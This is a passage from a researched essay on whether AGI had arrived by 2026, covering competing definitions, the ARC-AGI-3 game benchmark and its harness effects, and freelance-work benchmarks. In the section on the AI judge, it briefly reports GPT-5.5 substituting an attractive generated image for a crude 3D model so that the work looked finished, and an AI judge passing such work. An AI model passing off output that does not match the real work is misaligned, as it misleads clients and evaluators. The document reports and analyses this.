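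They thought the new models were general in the subjects they covered, the tasks they attempted, the languages they used and the kinds of data they could handle. Above all, the models could follow instructions for tasks that no engineer had planned for. For example, if a user asked for "equiantonyms" and explained that these are opposites with the same number of letters, a model would immediately try to produce some. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could not take instructions for new tasks.

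Agüera y Arcas and Norvig accepted that passing the exams didn't qualify the models to be lawyers or doctors, since developers often tune a model to the types of question on the test. So they were claiming breadth, not the ability to hold a job. By their standard, the accountant's software would count as general if it could fill in an unfamiliar form after reading a description of it, even if it had forgotten the form by the next morning. Patel complains about this kind of forgetting.

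Marcus replied the following week in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023), comparing the claim to Marvin Minsky's apparent belief in the 1960s that computer vision would take a summer. Agüera y Arcas still held his view in September 2026, when he told Musser, "We got AGI when we started to have language." He argues that predicting the next word well takes a great deal of knowledge about the world, so a model that masters it can do much else, even though the task looks as narrow as chess. In people, brain damage can destroy language and leave mathematics intact, but he says language models have no such clean division between language and reasoning.

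Two pioneers of AGI research disagreed with him in the same article. Joscha Bach said a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do from far less reading. Ben Goertzel said that OpenAI's Astra does only what he could do himself, but faster, and lacks a creative spark. It may well not be a mind like his, but a machine that could do whatever Goertzel can do, and do it faster, would be more than enough for most jobs.

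### The *Nature* comment

On February 2, 2026, *Nature* published "Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear", an invited Comment by the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen and David Danks, who works on data science and philosophy. They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they think any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but that people clearly have general intelligence and a pocket calculator clearly doesn't.

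Their standard of evidence is the one people apply to each other. Nobody looks inside a colleague's head to check for understanding. We judge from conversation and solved problems, and no single test decides the matter. Johnson, writing for the University of California San Diego, where the four teach, describes three levels of evidence:

- At the Turing-test level, a system can read, write and hold an adequate conversation.
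- At the expert level, it wins gold medals at olympiads, solves doctoral-level problems in several fields, and reasons competently about creative and practical matters.
- At the superhuman level, it makes revolutionary scientific discoveries.

Chen and colleagues say that the best language models have reached the first two levels, and that hardly any humans reach the third. They don't require a generally intelligent system to be perfect, master every field or work like a brain. They then answer objections, several of which are also relevant to jobs.

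| Objection to calling language models generally intelligent | Answer in the Comment |
|---|---|
| They have no model of the world | Having one requires only the ability to say what would happen if things were different |
| They have no body | Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesized speech |
| They set themselves no goals and wait for a request | The Oracle of Delphi answered only when asked, and a system like that could still be intelligent |
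| They state falsehoods with confidence | People have false memories and biases too |
| They need far more examples than a child does | A chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took a single year |

The answer about bodies fits poorly with the starting definition. As Daniel Story points out in a comment on the Daily Nous post, Chen and colleagues define AGI by what people can do, but call it bias when critics count tasks that involve movement. The point about chess is true of finished skill, but it won't persuade anyone who agrees with Chollet that intelligence is the efficiency of learning. Learning speed also matters in practice, since a shipping office can't wait ten years for its new software to learn chartering.

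The comparison with Delphi shows most clearly that the Comment addresses a different question from whether AI can do most jobs. An oracle that only answered questions could be very wise, but it would make a poor accountant, because nobody would ask it whether a client's third request to delay an invoice was a bad sign. Chen and colleagues don't claim otherwise. According to Johnson, they regard speed, efficiency and profitability as possible results of general intelligence, not as part of it. If they are right, general intelligence has arrived before the automation of most jobs, the reverse of the order Miessler expected, and isn't enough by itself to do those jobs.

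### Whether behavior is good enough evidence

The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected in the same Daily Nous discussion that a big enough look-up table could pass any typed test, as Block had argued. He added that a shopper can recognize fruit at a glance, but should stop trusting a glance after learning that many people are making convincing imitations. Similarly, good answers are weaker evidence of intelligence when they come from a machine that engineers built to produce them.

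Maudlin is right that knowing where an answer came from should affect what we conclude from it. A model that trained on the exam questions deserves less credit than a student who didn't. But months of varied work would test software, much as a suspicious shopper can test the fruit by cutting it open or tasting it. Maudlin would not accept good output as sufficient on its own, however much of it there was. He also says that language models prove an unintelligent system can produce mostly good output and still be of practical size, but this assumes that language models are unintelligent.

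In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argued that the Comment wrongly treats both people and language models as black boxes. We don't fully understand how brains produce thought, but we know that a language model works by statistically predicting the next piece of text. He thinks this is enough to explain what the model does without supposing that it understands anything, and that to establish AGI, someone would have to show that a system's known mechanism can't fully account for its behavior.

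No computer program could meet that condition, because a program's mechanism always accounts for its output. Vannacci says that AGI isn't impossible in principle, but his test would exclude every machine whose workings we know. We can also know what developers trained a model to do and still understand little about how it does it. Bergen, one of the Comment's four authors, told Johnson that researchers have built highly capable systems without understanding why they succeeded.

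Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, separates what would make AI intelligent from how anyone could find out whether it is. The Comment's three levels mainly address how to find out. Someone who agrees with Searle that running a program is not enough to make a mind can accept all the olympiad evidence and still reject the Comment's conclusion.

### Declarations from people with something to sell

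In January 2026 the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital declared that AGI was here. Its *2026: This is AGI* defines AGI as "the ability to figure things out", and describes how an agent might spend 31 minutes finding someone to manage a startup's relations with software developers. The agent searches job titles, finds that they don't show who is good at the work, and turns to recordings of conference talks. It then checks which speakers have an active online following, notices that one of them may be ready to leave her job, and drafts an email to her.

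Sequoia Capital calls this a functional definition, but the definition describes an ability without specifying how much work a system must do. Its recruiting example ends with a draft email, before anyone has interviewed the candidate or checked that she wants to move. The firm admits that agents still fail and sometimes head confidently in the wrong direction. It also says "We are investors" and encourages founders to build companies around such agents.

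Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells chips to AI companies, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had already been achieved. R&D World reports that he had in mind an agent that makes a popular app worth a billion dollars, which then "kind of dies away". This definition is based on money, and one lucky success would satisfy it. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had already objected to a similar proposal, that an AI should turn $100,000 into $1 million online, because being capable is not the same as making money.

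Huang also put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. That is a large concession, because Byrnes's definition of AGI includes founding a company and running it for years. On September 6, after OpenAI released Astra, Huang posted "AGI has arrived" without defining it. Marcus replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Forrester, a consultancy, agrees with Huang that AGI is here and accuses independent critics of moving the goalposts.

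The claim that OpenAI president Greg Brockman made for GPT-6 Astra was more of a personal opinion than the headlines suggested. He ended a press briefing on September 3 with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He thought OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left it "up to the reader to decide" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*).

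Brockman was speaking on the day his company released the product, and it isn't clear which definition of AGI he meant. Constantin gives OpenAI's definition as systems that are generally smarter than humans. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* uses the definition in OpenAI's charter and notes that the company's launch materials make no formal claim to have reached AGI. Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* notes that days earlier OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" and at best an irrelevant marketing term.

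Shane Legg, who helped popularize the term AGI, called such declarations premature, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. Google DeepMind, where he works, defines AGI as having the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. A fuller account in Chinese, 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), adds that Legg doesn't think Astra meets even OpenAI's definition. He isn't neutral, since he works for a competitor and was launching an institute to study the deployment of AGI. But his objection is hard to dismiss because it is based on a definition OpenAI chose.

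His colleague Demis Hassabis sets a far higher standard for AGI. When asked in January about Altman's wish that everyone would agree the world had "whooshed by" AGI, he answered "absolutely not". *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026) quotes him as requiring all the cognitive capabilities that people have, including those behind general relativity and Picasso's new styles, as well as physical skill. Marcus shares this definition. No accountant has all of these abilities, and neither did Einstein. By this standard, software could do every job in an accounting firm and still not be AGI.

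### Changing the definition

The claim that general intelligence is already here is most convincing as a claim about breadth. Language models attempt a wide range of tasks, including many their developers didn't anticipate, and they can learn a new one from an explanation in the same conversation. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig have a good case under a cognitive definition that requires no more than this.

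The claim needs more evidence to meet a stricter cognitive definition. Hendrycks and colleagues require lasting storage of new information, and Chollet requires efficient learning. Learning from an explanation that the model loses when the session ends meets neither requirement. Morris and colleagues require the ability to learn new skills, and it is debatable whether a skill that lasts an afternoon counts.

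The claim also fails under the functional definition. Broad abilities don't show that a system can do most jobs as well and as cheaply as people do, and none of the three declarations includes a count of jobs. Business Standard says that Astra comes closer than earlier OpenAI models to the autonomy in the charter's definition, but that doesn't compare Astra with human workers. ARC Prize, the organization behind ARC-AGI-3, said that Astra's high score on those puzzles wasn't proof of AGI, because the puzzle environments are closed and bound by rules in a way the real world isn't.

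### AGI as a date that nobody could mark

In 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor responded to an earlier round of declarations that AGI had arrived by arguing that AGI isn't a milestone. They contrast it with the atomic bomb. Everyone who watched the first test knew it had worked, and the weapon affected the war within weeks. They expect no such clear moment of success for AGI, and no such immediate effect.

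They argue that nobody will be able to observe the arrival of general intelligence, because no level of capability has special significance. They imagine a much better version of o3, the OpenAI model that had prompted the debate. It always finds the right web page, and when asked to play chess, it downloads a chess engine and wins. Such a system would meet some definitions of AGI. But it couldn't gain new skills from experience unless its developer updated it, and it would probably fail badly at many real tasks.

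Narayanan and Kapoor also expect no sudden economic effect. After a system becomes capable, companies have to build products around it, train their staff, reorganize the work and wait for laws and norms to adapt. Electricity and computers took decades to spread in this way. Meanwhile, people move to tasks that haven't been automated, so what counts as "most economically valuable work" keeps changing. They conclude that people can identify AGI only in retrospect, because AGI matters for its effects, and a system's effects aren't settled when it is released.

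The argument about slow adoption is plausible, but it has little bearing on whether automation is feasible. If software could do an accountant's whole job in 2030 and firms took until 2050 to use it, functional AGI for accounting would have existed for 20 years before employment figures showed it. Declaring in 2030 that it had arrived would have been correct, and might have helped a student choose a career.

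Whether capability has a threshold depends partly on how one measures it. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig describe work by Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo on tests of arithmetic. If a test contains only sums with five-digit numbers and gives no partial credit, small models fail everything and larger ones suddenly succeed. If it includes easier sums and gives credit for each correct digit, the same models improve smoothly with size, so the jump came from the scoring.

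Employers often score work strictly, by whether the whole project comes out right. In the earlier example of 100-step projects, raising accuracy from 99 to 99.9 percent per step raised the success rate from 37 to 90 percent. Steady improvement in the software could therefore quite quickly change what work a firm can hand over to it. Occupations would reach that point at different times, so the whole economy might still change gradually, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

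Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, compares the approach of AGI to driving into the San Francisco Bay Area, where the boundary blurs only as one gets close. Similarly, nobody in 1997 needed to choose between Gubrud's definition of AGI and a stricter one, because existing machines met neither. Present systems satisfy some definitions and fail others, so whether they count as AGI now depends on the definition.

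But Los Angeles is outside the Bay Area and San Francisco is inside it, even if people disagree about the towns in between. The lack of a line shows that the distinction has degrees, and a difference of degree can be large. An accountant can tell a business that has slid into insolvency over several months from one with plenty of money in the bank, even if there was no obvious day on which the first business failed.

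The ability to learn new work can also have degrees. The ship-chartering test would measure how much practice the model needed compared with a human newcomer. A model that needed twice as much would be far more useful to an employer with unusual work than one that needed a thousand times as much, even if nobody could say at which multiple general intelligence begins.

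## How general the abilities of present systems are

The ship-chartering test would take months. A quicker way to test the same ability is to put a system into a game it has never seen, without telling it the rules or the goal, and count how many moves it needs to win. ARC-AGI-3, one of Chollet's puzzle tests, consists of such games. Its 2026 results are some of the best evidence on whether systems that do more work are also becoming more general.

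### Games without instructions

In the games described in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, click on a cell or undo a move, without being told what any of these actions does. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures, and they require only basic ideas, such as that objects persist and that things fall and bounce. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. People can solve most of the games in a few minutes.

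ARC Prize published 25 of the 135 games and keeps the other 110 private. It uses 55 of the private games (the "semi-private" set) to test commercial models. It made the private games harder than the public ones and unlike them, so that practice on the public games would help less.

The score for each level is

(*h* / *a*)²

where *a* is the number of actions the system took and *h* is the number that a typical successful human took. A system that needs twice as many actions as the person scores 25 percent. One that needs five times as many scores 4 percent, and the testers end the run there. Only moves in the game count, so thinking is free. In a game of five levels, the last is worth a third of the score and the first a fifteenth. ARC Prize also caps the credit for beating the human number, so that a clever shortcut on one level can't make up for levels the system never finished.

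ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100 percent of the games. This is true in the sense that it kept a game only if at least two of the ten members of the public who tried it finished every level. Because *h* is the median among people who finished the level, those who gave up don't affect it, and a score of 100 percent means playing as well as a typical person who succeeds. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs that the average tester scored 48 percent on the public games. Alberto, in the newsletter post *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, says that people reliably score above 90 percent. OpenAI has an interest in a low figure, but its estimate fits better with a rule that admits a game even if eight in ten testers fail it.

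| When | Model | Score on the semi-private games, standard setup |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| Between March and July | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% |
| Between March and July | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Between March and July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The launch scores were slightly different at first. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a best score of 0.37 percent, when ARC Prize still compared systems with the second-best of ten players. ARC Prize later switched to the median player, which made little difference because the scores were so low. When Sol reached 7.8 percent, Alberto guessed that models would reach the top of the scale by the end of the year if the trend held.

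Squaring makes progress look more sudden than it is. A system that cuts its actions from four times the human number to twice the human number raises its score from 6 to 25 percent. But squaring explains less of the rise in scores than one would expect. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that recent models tend either to miss how a game works or to play it about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize admits it was wrong to expect that AI would keep needing many more moves than people, even in games it could win.

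### Two harnesses, two scores

Astra also scored 99.9 percent on the same games. The difference came from the harness, the software that controls what a model remembers, which tools it has and how it plans. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) notes that the benchmark leaves these choices open.

ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same minimal program for every company's model. The model can write notes and see them again on later moves, but its private reasoning is lost after each move. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's developer built. For Astra, it keeps the private reasoning from move to move. When the record gets too long, it replaces older material with a summary, a process OpenAI calls compaction.

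OpenAI had argued for these features in July, after Sol's low score. The official harness discarded Sol's earlier reasoning, so Sol had to work out the game again at every move. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. Turning both features on raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent and cut its output to a sixth of what it had been.

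ARC Prize tested Astra at several levels of reasoning effort, and these four show the pattern (costs are to the nearest thousand dollars).

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,000) | 98.6% ($17,000) |
| High | 54.8% ($41,000) | 99.9% ($19,000) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,000) | 98.0% ($21,000) |
| None | 35.2% ($50,000) | 96.7% ($23,000) |

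Astra did better in the Standard harness with no private reasoning than with a little. Perhaps a model that can't reason privately writes more of its thinking in its notes, which the harness keeps. What Astra could remember affected its performance much more than how long it thought.

The title of TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the case. The article is right that many reports, including TNW's own, wrongly compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, since the two models had used different harnesses. (OpenAI's launch page for Astra prints the two numbers in the same row and mentions Astra's harness in a footnote.) But the same two features raised Sol's score only to 38.3 percent, and on the easier public games, so Astra itself must have contributed most of the rest.

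ARC Prize uses the Standard score to compare models like for like because every model plays through the same interface, and it thinks a future AGI should be able to win that way. This reasoning is persuasive for comparing Astra with Opus 5, but less so for comparing Astra with people, because a person playing a game remembers what they were thinking a move ago. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet himself accepts general settings that are open to every customer, but objects to harnesses that are built for the test or contain knowledge of its format.

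With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96 percent of levels. But the 99.9 percent run cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid human testers about $13 per game attempted and another $5 per game completed.

ARC Prize warned from the start that a top score wouldn't prove a system was AGI, and it doesn't claim that Astra is. Unlike the games, an accountant's work has no final level, and its rules change with tax law. The games also have little room left to show improvement. On the Provider Adapter, they could hardly distinguish Astra from newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* places at the top of a general index.

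### Learning a game or having practiced it

A high score on games meant to be unfamiliar is evidence of generality only if the model had not seen similar material before. ARC Prize believes that developers had trained models on material close to its two earlier tests, whether on purpose or not. During one check, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used those tests' numerical code for colors (3 for green, 6 for magenta), although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the test.

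Developers can benefit from such training without having the secret puzzles. They can have a model write and solve new puzzles of the same kind, check the solutions with a program, and train the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of these, hardly any puzzle on the real test will be very different from one the model has practiced. This wide coverage looks the same as general ability until the model is given a different sort of problem.

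Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3 may reflect training on similar games. Anthropic developed the model after the benchmark's format became public, and it scored 20 times as high as Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares this with results on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private collection of puzzle games. Opus 5 scored 43.4 there, level with two other recent models, and improved far less over Opus 4.8. In a game with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same genre, although the Witness results can't confirm what Anthropic trained it on.

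Ning's result concerns transfer, which is how much improving at one kind of task helps with another. In principle, one could measure transfer by training a model on some games and dividing its gain on quite different games by its gain on similar ones. The closer the ratio is to one, the more general the skills the model has learned. But this requires a common scale and knowledge of the training data. Witness and ARC-AGI-3 are scored differently, and Anthropic hasn't explained the improvement, so the comparison suggests that transfer is limited but doesn't show how limited it is.

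Other evidence from games is no easier to interpret. OpenAI points out that Sol won a randomized challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, which came out after Sol's training data ended. Sol therefore could not have practiced the game in training, but its training data could still have included a great deal of writing about the first *Slay the Spire*.

It is easier to check whether a harness transfers, because its designers know which games they built it for. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games and then tried them on the rest. A harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from zero to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored zero with or without it. The model could evidently read the screen and make moves in the first game but lacked a strategy, so the people who supplied one did the part of the work that required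 general ability.

A model can also get the strategy from another model. Agno, which makes software for AI agents, reports that a small Gemini model scored 37 on the public games by itself and 96 after receiving a stronger model's notes on them. These are the vendor's own figures, and they are not evidence of generality, because the notes contained what the player was supposed to discover. This may still be good enough for an employer, since one expensive system could work out how a shipping office operates and write instructions for a hundred cheap ones.

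By contrast, the retained reasoning and compaction that helped Astra are not specific to these games, so gains from them count toward the generality of the whole system, just as a better memory would make a person a better learner. Astra may also have practiced on similar games, and testing it with a different harness cannot show whether it did. ARC Prize's private games reduce this problem because their rules are unlike those of the public games, but all of the games are still turn-based puzzles on a colored grid.

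### Ten abilities

ARC-AGI-3 tests learning in one narrow setting, while Hendrycks and colleagues look for gaps across the whole range of human mental abilities. They divide each of their ten broad abilities into narrower ones and test these with tasks adapted from tests for people. General knowledge, for instance, consists of common sense, science, social science, history and culture, each counting for 2 percent of the total score. They scored two models this way.

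| Ability, worth 10% each | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

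Scores rose for seven of the ten abilities, but memory storage stayed at zero. Its tasks are close to what Patel wanted from his software. One is to learn a person's preferences and corrections and apply them "consistently and unprompted over time".

Hendrycks and colleagues' project page gives totals for these two models only, so the 57 percent describes the AI of 2025. Developers have worked on memory since then. In OpenAI's programming tool, for example, Astra can keep notes through a long session and search earlier parts of it. Whether that should earn points for storage depends on whether such notes count as memory, which is the same dispute as the one about harnesses.

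Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the ten abilities equally to favor breadth. Changing the weights makes little difference, even if some abilities matter more than others. If memory storage counted for 20 percent and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5's score would fall only from 57 to 51 percent. Adding the ten scores together is a more serious problem, because it lets excellent mathematics make up for having no lasting memory. Under a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together before taking a root, both models would get zero. Many jobs are closer to this, since skill at mathematics would not make up for an accountant forgetting every client overnight.

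### Jagged ability

People call AI "jagged" when it does very well at some things and badly at others that seem easier. GPT-5.6 Sol was an example in 2026. OpenAI credits it with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, but it scored 7.8 percent on puzzle games that ordinary people can learn in minutes.

Some of that jaggedness came from how the test was set up. On the public games, Sol scored 13.3 percent, about 35 points below OpenAI's estimate for the average tester. When its reasoning was retained and its record summarized, the gap shrank to about 10 points. Sol was still remarkably poor at these games for a system that could settle an open problem, though much less so than its official score suggested.

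Astra's results are uneven too. OpenAI reports 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, which it lists under professional work. These figures are weaker evidence of uneven ability because they come from different tests and have no human scores for comparison, so AutomationBench may be hard for people as well.

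In April, ARC Prize called "jagged" an imprecise description. It argued that reasoning models do well where their training covered the subject well and a program can check answers exactly, as in much of mathematics and programming. In its view, models are strongest where companies have paid for data and automatic checks, while human reasoning isn't tied to knowledge of a subject in this way. This overstates the contrast with people, since a chess master reasons far better about chess than about contracts. But the account explains why a model can be very good at proofs and poor at a simple game. Astra's success on private games fits it less well, unless OpenAI had trained Astra on many similar ones.

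### What the results do to the four positions

ARC Prize's account of where models succeed supports people who expect AI to automate most jobs before it has a general ability to learn. It closely matches their claim that developers can train systems wherever there are records or scores. But Astra's results make the order they predict less certain. If the models that automate office tasks also learn new games in fewer moves than people, general learning may arrive with the automation or before it, even if the jobs don't require it.

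Patel and others think that most jobs require human-like general intelligence. Their evidence was stronger in 2025, when Sutskever could say that models generalize dramatically worse than people. Astra can now cope with small novelties, at least in closed games. But these games take a person 20 minutes at most, while Patel's editors improved over months. The results from the two harnesses also lend some support to his complaint about written notes, because at maximum effort Astra lost more than a third of its score when it had to rely on notes it had chosen to keep.

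The results count most against the claim that present methods fail on unfamiliar problems. In about half a year, the best score on games designed to be unfamiliar rose from 0.5 to 62.7 percent under the less generous harness. Marcus could reply that the games have become familiar, and Ning's findings about Opus 5 give that reply some support. But he would then need to say in advance which problems are unfamiliar enough to count. The results don't affect Searle's argument, because he never denied that a program could win games.

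People who think general intelligence is already here can now cite Chollet's standard, since needing few actions in a new game is a form of efficient skill acquisition. The main evidence against them is the score of zero for memory storage, which is a year old. People who think there is no clear point at which general intelligence begins have a stronger case than before, because Astra scored both 62.7 and 99.9 percent on the same day even under Chollet's standard, which is unusually exact and includes a formula and a human baseline.

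## How much paid work present systems can complete

AI finishes much less paid work than one would expect from its scores on games and mathematics. Four tests measure this with increasingly realistic work: separate office tasks, longer workflows that a program can grade, whole freelance projects, and the regular duties of one research organization. Records also show what clients and employers have stopped hiring people to do, but these are harder to interpret.

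### Tasks and workflows

In OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, models do tasks that many professions share, such as writing, web searches and administration, and experts from those professions compare the results with a professional's work. Mazeika and colleagues wrote in 2025 that models already nearly matched humans on such tasks. They took this as a sign that AI could help people do their jobs, but not as a measure of whether it could carry out a whole project.

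Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark co-led by a group at the University of California, Berkeley, uses longer tasks. One is to calculate legal fees from a billing register under a jurisdiction's rules, and another is to find why a company's payment system keeps failing. A program grades each result against a hidden answer. The current version has 122 public tasks from 55 sub-industries, all non-physical.

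Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* in late November 2026. It fully completed 56 of the 122 tasks, or 45.9 percent, and scored 77.4 percent when partly correct work earned credit. GPT-6 Astra completed 42.6 percent and scored 73.1 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, completed 30.3 percent. The newer models also did better on the tasks they failed. If a completed task earns full credit, Carbon averaged about 58 percent on its failed tasks, compared with 26 percent for Sol.

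The exam includes only work that a program can grade, which should be the easiest kind to train a model to do. The top-scoring system still failed more than half the tasks.

### Whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to how people buy work. Mazeika and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, recruited 358 experienced freelancers and bought samples of their past work. This gave them 550 projects. They added a few from other sources, removed unsuitable ones, and ended up with 240. In one, a client wants a 3D model of an existing engagement ring with a differently shaped stone, and realistic pictures of it in rose and yellow gold.

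The professionals had charged $143,991 for the 240 projects. Half the projects took 11.5 hours or less, and the median price was $200. A few very large ones raised the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

Trained evaluators and subject experts compare the AI's files with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues chose this overall judgment over a checklist because a design can meet every item and still look amateurish. Evaluators agreed more than 94 percent of the time.

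This standard is demanding because every human sample came from a specialist who had completed the job successfully. Another freelancer given the same brief would presumably do worse on some projects. In other ways, the index is easier than freelancing. Besides projects with client contact, Mazeika and colleagues left out categories such as local photography, which requires being on site, and back-end programming, which evaluators couldn't easily inspect in a web browser. The final set covers 23 of the 64 categories on Upwork, the freelance marketplace.

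| When published | Model | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best agent at launch | 2.5% |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

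The July figures come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In *Import AI 464*, Clark (2026) gave an early rate of 16.1 percent for Fable 5, based on 218 of the 240 projects. The November figures come from the November 10 leaderboard, as reproduced in *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?*, a Dutch news report from Welingelichte Kringen.

### What changed besides the models

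The rise up to July came partly from better models and partly from the testers' improvements to the setup. Each model worked on a full computer desktop with more than 30 professional programs, including Blender for 3D work and Audacity for sound. It could take screenshots, click and type, and had up to 24 hours per project.

The testers also added a worker-critic loop, in which one AI agent does the project and a second reviews it as a demanding client would, opening the files and checking them against the brief. The first agent revises its work until the critic accepts it or the money runs out. The Center for AI Safety found this useful because agents tend to overrate their own work.

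Fable 5 had a budget limit of $150 per project, compared with $50 for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The testers set the higher limit because Fable 5 costs more for each word it processes, and they wanted most projects to finish within budget. But they also say that spending more in the loop can produce better work, so Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 may partly reflect its larger budget.

Functional AGI must do jobs as cheaply as people, so the cost of failed attempts counts. If every attempt used its whole budget, each acceptable project would have cost about $950 from Fable 5 ($150 / 0.158) and about $600 from Opus 4.8. The professionals charged $633 on average. The AI figures are upper limits, since many attempts cost less, but they exclude the hours a person would need to find the good results among the bad ones. Mazeika and colleagues measure savings with "autoflation", which uses the cheapest successful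 method for each project. It excludes money spent on failures, as if the buyer knew in advance which projects the AI would get right.

At a 41.3 percent success rate, the same $150 limit would mean spending at most about $360 per acceptable project. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) also puts the new model's price below Fable 5.1's.

Fable 5.2 completed 99 projects, up from 43 for Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released about ten weeks earlier. This is by far the largest jump in the index's history, but it depends on one model whose score appeared the day after its release. A change in setup or budget could explain part of it. The Center for AI Safety says the record is doubling every three months and that AI may soon do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people. Welingelichte Kringen replies that this is a forecast, that the best model still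 failed on 58.7 percent of projects, and that a percentage can't keep doubling.

### Why the AI judge was too generous

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace human evaluators. The judge opened both sets of files and assessed whether a client would accept the AI's version. The testers adjusted its strictness until it passed about 3 percent of older models' projects, as human evaluators had. They then used it to evaluate work from two newer models.

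| Model | Passed by people | Passed by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Older models | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could be used to compare them but not to measure how much work they could do.

In one project, a client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, which a professional would produce from a 3D model. GPT-5.5 built a crude, misshapen model, so it used an image generator to make an attractive picture that wasn't based on the model. Anyone who opened the 3D file would notice the mismatch. The AI judge tended to miss such problems because, like the AI workers, it was bad at operating the software.

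The worker-critic loop may have made the problem worse. A worker that revises its output until it passes an AI critic's review will tend to produce work that also passes an AI judge's, whether or not a client would want it. Catalini and colleagues' term "counterfeit utility" describes the bathroom picture well. A similar fake would be harder to notice in a set of accounts.

### Winning on tasks and failing on projects

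A model can match professionals on most office tasks but complete only a fifth of freelance projects. Both tests compare the AI's work with a professional's, so the difference in results must come from the size or kind of work rather than the scoring.

Project size could explain this result, by the same arithmetic as for the earlier 100-step projects. A model that does acceptable work on 80 percent of tasks would complete 0.8⁷, or 21 percent, of projects that consist of seven such tasks. (Seven was chosen to match Astra's rate.) The same calculation makes the index's rapid rise look less abrupt.

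| Acceptable work on each task | Projects completed, at seven tasks each |
|---|---|
| 59% | 2.5% |
| 80% | 21% |
| 88% | 41% |

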